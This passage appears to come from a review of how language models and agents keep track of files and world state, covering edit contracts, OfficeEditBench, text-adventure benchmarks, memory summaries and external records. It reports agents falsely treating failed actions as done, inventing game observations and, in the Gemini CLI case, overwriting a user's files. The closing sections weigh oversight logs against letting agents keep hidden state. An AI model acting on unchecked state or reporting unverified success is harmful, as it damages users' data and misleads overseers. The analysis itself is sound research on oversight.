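| Contract with review | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Whole-file replacement let no planted faults through, but it completed fewer than 5% of the tasks. Only the methods with contracts were both safe and useful.

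The test inserted the 132 faults itself after the models had made their edits, so the count doesn't mean that models damaged the files in most cases when they used patches. A plain patch involves no later check that could detect such faults. The models that wrote the contracts did not know which faults to expect, yet their contracts covered all of them. This makes the zeros for contracts more informative than if the contracts had been written to fit the test.

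Git, the standard program for managing versions of code, shows why comparing versions is not enough. It merges two sets of changes automatically unless they conflict. In the 36 trials where the only complication was someone else's changes to the files, Git succeeded every time. In the other 144, it merged 140 edits without reporting a conflict, and 123 of these contained a planted fault. Git has no information about what the user asked for, so it can only check whether the changes fit together as text.

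A contract mainly prevents preservation errors and can't ensure that the model makes the right update. In a follow-up study, one model had to change the heading "What is Deep Learning?" but changed the same words in a nearby comment instead. The edit satisfied the contract because it affected only two permitted lines.

Contracts can also be too strict. In an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, agents completed 46 of 48 tasks under contracts written by a model and 44 of 48 under contracts that the task authors wrote to allow as little as possible. The difference could easily be chance, but in at least one case the agent detected a planted fault, abandoned its edit and left the task undone.

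The evidence is limited to small models and short, local changes to LaTeX files. The comparison in the table is also only descriptive. The researchers had required in advance that every reviewed contract pass its setup checks, and one of 180 failed. They therefore count the test as formally inconclusive, although one failure hardly weakens the contrast between 0 faults and more than 120. Writing a contract would be harder for many of the edits in DELEGATE-52. For example, a limit on changed lines does little to protect a ledger when the instruction is to split the whole ledger into new files.

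### Spreadsheets, slides and reports

Office files also contain things that a reader may not see, such as formulas, hidden worksheets and the data behind a chart. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) introduced OfficeEditBench, 170 tasks that test whether an assistant makes every necessary change to such files and leaves the rest alone.

In one task, a workbook gives California's January electricity total as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of the correct 20,075,477. The assistant must correct the workbook, the chart in a slide presentation and the conclusions that depend on the number. Correcting only the workbook is an update error, which Wu and Wu call under-editing. Changing the source records as well is a preservation error, which they call over-editing.

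An answer passes only if it meets every requirement. The table gives the results for three commercial assistants in September 2026. The records for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, list GPT-6 Sol as its model.

| Assistant | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 43 of 50 | 37 of 70 | 0 of 50 |
| Doubao | 29 of 50 | 35 of 70 | 0 of 50 |
| Codex | 42 of 50 | 44 of 70 | 0 of 50 |

Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. Depending on the workbook, this would be a minor nuisance or a serious leak.

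Some medium tasks produced errors that are easy to miss because the result looks right. In one, the operator who ran WorkBuddy reported that it had replaced a formula for an average with its current value. The number was correct, but it would no longer update when the data changed. In another, WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but dropped the condition that the invoice must comply with the rules. It also changed the definition of a late flight to a delay of 15 minutes or more, but left a flight delayed by exactly 15 minutes labelled as on time.

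Each hard task involves a spreadsheet, a presentation, a text document and evidence about which changes are approved. The assistants almost always returned files that opened. In all 49 sets of files that Codex delivered, the check for text that should have stayed the same failed, and the equivalent check for spreadsheet content failed in 35. But over-editing can't be the only reason for the zero scores, because no assistant made all the required updates in any task.

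Some of these failures may be harmless, because many checks compare exact text or formulas and can reject an acceptable alternative. Wu and Wu confirmed that their own reference solutions passed all 50 hard tasks and that unchanged files failed all of them, but no independent reviewers have judged the assistants' files. The zeros show that the files did not meet the full specification, but not how many of them an office would have accepted after small corrections.

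## Agents that must keep track of a world through a long task

An agent is a language model that acts on its surroundings, receives the result and acts again until it finishes a task. Grid-Bench gives a model the complete starting state, but an agent usually observes only part of the state at a time, such as the description of one room, and has to work out the rest from earlier observations. This adds two sources of error. The agent may never have observed something important, or it may record a failed action as successful.

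### Text adventures

Text adventures are a good test of keeping track of a world because the player sees only one room at a time. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 games from the 1980s company Infocom, some of which take people more than 30 hours. A model can enter up to 500 commands per game and has no tools. Its whole history stays in the prompt, and it can return to any earlier point in the game. The score is the average share of milestones reached.

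GPT-5 had the best score in August 2025, at 37.8%, or 70.0% when the prompt included Infocom's official hint booklets. The hints lengthen the prompt and don't track the state for the model, so most of the gap between the two scores probably comes from not knowing how to solve the puzzles.

Other failures clearly involved keeping track of the state. In *Zork I*, models misremembered the room where they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most models struggled to get back down a cliff, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used to climb it. As histories grew, some past 100,000 tokens, models walked in circles, repeated old actions instead of making new plans, and acted as if they had picked up items that they hadn't.

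More recent scores come from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, which they have updated with models from late 2026. The best models now score above 90% on the synthetic games in this collection, such as those from TextWorld and ALFWorld. They do much worse on Jericho, a set of 54 games written for people. The table gives the average percentage of available points:

| Player | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
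|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 |
| Walkthrough | 58.2 | 95.8 |

The step limit doesn't explain most of the gap. GPT-6 Astra never earned full points in 29 of the games, yet in 21 of those a player following a walkthrough can earn full points in 500 steps or fewer.

Part of GPT-6 Astra's score comes from prior knowledge. On the first step of *Zork I*, its reasoning summary included a statement that it knew the standard walkthrough. Earlier models also started remembered sequences but tended to get stuck in loops after a death or an unexpected event, whereas GPT-6 Astra returned to the sequence and continued. Recovering requires working out which steps are complete, so it is evidence of tracking. It is weaker evidence that the model could explore an unfamiliar world equally well.

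### Commands that don't fit the world

Cui and colleagues replay each run in the game engine and compare the agent's commands with the true state. If an agent types "take lamp" where there is no lamp, they call it a hallucination when the game contains no lamp and has never mentioned one, a stale reference when the game mentioned a lamp that no longer exists, and a scope violation when the lamp is in a room the agent has left. A second detector counts failed commands that the agent keeps repeating, including whole loops of commands.

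The median model setup made 32 of these errors per game. In the first 100 steps of Jericho games, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1, or about one every 14 steps. In an earlier group of strong models, about half of the Jericho runs contained a repeated cycle of actions, whether or not the models reasoned at length. But the reasoning models made progress in the last 25 steps more often, in 34% of runs compared with 20% for the models that did not reason.

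The detectors miss wrong beliefs that produce sensible commands. Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* describes a run of the game *9:05* in which Claude Opus was carrying a wallet but acted as if it had left the wallet behind, and drove back to get it. The wallet existed and was within reach, so this mistake fits none of the three categories.

Some models invented observations. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its command as plain text, it often went on to write the game's reply, more turns and sometimes an ending. It then treated this invented text as fact. Cui and colleagues found such continuations in 478 of 1,100 responses, and the average peak score in matched runs fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. They therefore had the affected models submit each command through a tool. Claude Opus 5.5 plays normally without the tool.

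### Arcade games drawn with characters

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 118 arcade-style games in which the model doesn't have to remember the map. At every step, the model receives the current map drawn with characters, a key to the symbols, the rules in plain English and its own position, but no record of earlier steps.

GPT-4o-mini won about 10% of its games, and only half of its steps were meaningful, meaning they changed the score or the game world. Waiting, walking into a wall and undoing a recent move did not count. A model with no record of its last move can't tell when it is undoing that move, which may explain some of the wasted steps. But including as many as 20,000 tokens of history did not significantly improve performance. For these older models, reading the map and planning seem to have been bigger problems than forgetting.

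### Full history or summary

An agent's designer has to decide what the prompt should contain. Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, tested this by keeping each model fixed and changing only how the prompt described the state. They used open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of task:

- Tower of Hanoi with three disks.
- Messenger, a grid game in which the agent collects a message and takes it to a goal while avoiding an enemy.
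- BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with instructions such as picking up a particular object.

The prompt always contained the current observation. It also included either the full history or a summary of at most 25 tokens, which the same model rewrote after each step. For Hanoi, Wong and colleagues added a third version, in which a program supplied a correct summary. The scores are the share of disks on the goal peg at the end:

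| Model | Full history | Model's summary | Correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 3.8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

In Hanoi the observation already shows every disk, so even a correct summary adds no information. The first two models probably did better because the summary removed a distracting history. The summaries these models wrote themselves helped less than correct ones, which suggests they contained mistakes. The smallest model could not use a summary.

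The paper's main comparison shows larger gains, including a perfect Hanoi score for Llama 3.3 70B, but these scores appear to have been rescaled. One average is 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.17, which is impossible if no run can score above 1. Other tables give different scores for some of the same conditions, and the two sets match if the main table was rescaled so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1. Reversing this gives Llama 3.3 70B about 0.48 with the full history and 0.66 with summaries. The summaries still helped, but the model placed only two of three disks on average.

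Summaries worked less well when the agent needed details. In Messenger, Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries that named nearby characters but left out how far away they were. On BabyAI's door-opening task, Qwen3-VL 32B succeeded in eight of ten runs with the full history and four of ten with summaries, though this difference could be due to chance. Some models' summaries also wrongly recorded that the agent had picked up an object, which could lead the agent to stop early as if it had finished.

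### Prose or structured state

Wong and colleagues also varied the notation. Here is the same Hanoi position in three forms, with −1 filling the unused places in the matrix:

```
Prose        Disks 2, 1 and 0 are on peg A. B and C are empty.
Dictionary   {"A": [2, 1, 0], "B": [], "C": []}
Matrix       [[2, 1, 0], [-1, -1, -1], [-1, -1, -1]]
```

Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 with prose, 0.27 with the dictionary and 0.22 with the matrix. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored higher with the dictionary (0.45) than with prose (0.33), but the difference was not statistically significant. Typical mistakes were moving a disk from an empty peg and treating −1 as a disk.

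In Messenger, DeepSeek-R1 14B improved from 0.58 to 0.75 when the prose also gave the agent's coordinates, but fell to 0.39 when symbols replaced the prose. The game describes its characters with synonyms, and the symbols removed the words that a model needs to tell the enemy from the goal.

Wong and colleagues conclude that prose is the safest choice across models, while structured formats suit models with more training on code. This conclusion applies to the text a model reads, so a harness can still store the state as a dictionary, which a program can check, and turn it into prose for each prompt.

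### Maps that the model draws

For the spatial tasks, Wong and colleagues added either an image of the scene or an instruction to draw a text map while reasoning. On BabyAI's pick-up task, they also tried supplying a correct text map generated by a program. The table gives successful runs out of 25:

| Model | No map | Image | Model draws map | Correct map supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6 | 7 | 17 | 4 |
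| LLaVA 7B | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 3.8B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Qwen2.5-VL did far better when it drew the map itself than when it was given a perfect one. The larger Qwen3-VL 32B went from one success in ten to ten in ten when it drew its own map, though it was not tested with a supplied one. Wong and colleagues infer that drawing helps because it makes the model work out step by step where things are. This agrees with earlier results on Gomoku, where models found lines more reliably after spelling out the board.

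The comparison with supplied maps depends on one model, because the other two gained little or nothing from either kind of map. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the supplied map may also have used a layout that Qwen2.5-VL had trouble reading. Asking the model to redraw the correct map before acting would help separate these explanations. Drawing a map can also reduce success, as on the simplest BabyAI task, where Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 24 times without a map and 15 times when it drew one.

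An agent with an accurate map must still work out how the world behaves. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, the blogger derekjames built a harness that saves a map, reads it back at every step and lets the agent check its inventory. Recent models still failed a small custom game because they could not work out a room that rotates when the player turns a crank. A later post, *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, reports the first success.

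### What a harness carries forward

The choice of what to carry from step to step also matters for the strongest models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. GPT-6 Astra's notes were compact and precise. One recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

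At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with these notes and 98.6% when the second harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. The notes must have left out something useful or made it harder to use. ARC Prize could not read the hidden reasoning, so we don't know what was missing.

An agent may also record the right observations without drawing the conclusion it needs. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.7 learned that one action rotated a container and saw that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern, and it scored zero on that game.

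Agents have improved quickly on another test of long play, in which the research group Epoch AI has them play a board game repeatedly. At first their scores stayed roughly flat, well below those of expert players. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have averaged above the median human.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's run of *Pokémon Blue*, streamed in 2025, shows how stored information can differ in reliability. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the harness, which an independent developer built. The harness read facts such as the player's position from the game's memory and automatically added each explored tile to a map. The model wrote its own goals and summaries of past events.

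Gemini finished the game, but false information in its goals and summaries could persist for a long time. For example, it spent many hours looking for a drink called Tea to get past some guards. A later remake of the game requires Tea, but *Pokémon Blue* doesn't contain it. The automatic map recorded where things were, so it could not correct a mistake about what the game required.

### Memory that a model rewrites

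A summary that replaces the history turns small omissions into permanent losses. If m(t) is the memory and o(t) the observation at time t, and a(t) is the action, each rewrite has the form

m(t+1) = G(m(t), a(t), o(t+1))

where G is the language model. If each rewrite keeps a particular fact with probability 0.99, the compounding formula gives that fact about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. Once it is gone, the agent can recover it only by observing it again. A false statement is similarly hard to remove, because the evidence against it may have disappeared with the old history. This differs from self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after reading its earlier ones, though a bad summary could cause both problems.

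A single rewrite can also lose almost all of an agent's notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls this context collapse and gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The agent had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and was 66.7% accurate. At the next step, the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

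The paper's remedy is to store notes as separate numbered entries. A model generates a few additions or changes, and an ordinary program merges them into the list, leaving the other entries unchanged. As with state differences and patches, this prevents most preservation errors. The program also removes near-duplicates to limit the list's length.

These notes are mainly lessons about how to do tasks, which stay valid longer than facts about a changing world. If an agent adds "the key is in the hall" and later "the key is in the attic", both entries remain, but only one is true. A record of the current state therefore needs one entry for each changing fact, so that a new value replaces the old one.

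### Keeping the state outside the model

*Statler* (2023), a system for controlling robots, keeps the world state in a separate written record and uses a language model in two roles. The reader receives the user's request and the current state, then writes the robot's next actions. The writer receives a description of what the robot did and updates the state. In one task, clean blocks become dirty when they touch dirty ones. A camera can't see this change, so the robot depends on the record.

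This separation always gives the reader an explicit state, so it doesn't have to reconstruct one from a long conversation. But the writer is still a language model, so it can make update and preservation errors. If the robot drops a block and nobody reports it, the writer may record a move that never happened.

A database can prevent more of these errors by allowing only checked operations. Suppose that a warehouse agent can change a stock record only through a command such as

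move(item, from, to, quantity)

The program can reject the command if either shelf doesn't exist or if the first shelf has too few items. It changes both shelves together or neither, and it leaves all other records alone. These guarantees are stronger than those of an edit contract, which usually can't check what the new text means.

The database still can't check whether a correctly formed entry is true. Suppose the agent misreads shelf B1 as B7 and records ten boxes of bolts on B7. If shelf B7 exists, the command passes every check, and every later query returns the wrong location. The record may even make the mistake harder to notice, because other agents and people have good reason to trust a database that never loses or corrupts an entry.

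Looking again before acting can catch such a mistake. An agent that checks shelf B7 before sending someone to fetch the bolts will find them missing, and Claude Opus could have avoided its drive in *9:05* by checking its inventory. Looking again is also the only one of these safeguards that detects changes made by others. But it covers only what the agent can see at that moment, and the world may change again before the agent acts. The agent may also misread the label the same way twice. Each check takes time, so careful checks make the most sense before actions that the agent can't undo.

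The agent can also write a program that simulates the world. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra doing this when it had a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program for navigation, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It wrote another program to compare the simulation's predictions with what happened. A simulation program applies the same rules the same way every time, unlike a language model acting as the game engine, and the agent can use it to test a plan without risk.

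A simulation still gives wrong answers if its rules or starting state are wrong. Comparing its predictions with observations reveals many of these errors, but only in situations the agent has encountered. The comparison can also miss an error if the prediction and the observation depend on the same faulty reading. For example, if the code that reads the board always mistakes a guard for a wall, the predicted and observed states may both show a wall, so they match even though both are wrong.

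### What an agent's own account is worth

An agent that is wrong about the state of its world can do harm without intending to. In July 2025, Ars Technica reported that a user had asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. According to the user's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file overwrote the one before it. The user concluded that the agent should have checked the result of each command before continuing.

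A wrong state also leads to false reports. A BabyAI agent whose summary wrongly lists a step as completed would report success if asked, and the report would match its memory. The same would be true of Claude Opus 4.8 when it treated an invented ending as part of the game. Propositional probes would not detect these errors, because the model's reports agree with what it represents.

Asking the agent to explain itself therefore provides little independent evidence, because its explanation comes from the same memory as the mistake. A second model that reads only that memory has the same problem. Wong and colleagues propose pairing agents with verifiers because small omissions and invented facts build up in the state a model maintains. A verifier is most useful if it can inspect the world directly, as Cui and colleagues do when they replay a run in the game engine.

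Outside a game, an overseer usually can't replay everything. But the harness can save every command and raw response in a log that the agent can't edit, and a separate program can check the final files or records. The log also helps distinguish an honest mistake from deception. If the agent reported that a file was safe and no response had indicated otherwise, it may have lacked the information. If an error message had appeared just before the report, the agent either overlooked it or concealed it, and investigators would need more evidence to tell which.

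The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this kind of oversight may reduce performance. GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it had to carry everything forward in notes that people can read than when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. Developers who want the best performance therefore have a reason to let agents keep a state that overseers can't inspect. If they do, the log of commands and responses becomes more important, because the visible notes may omit information that the agent acted on.
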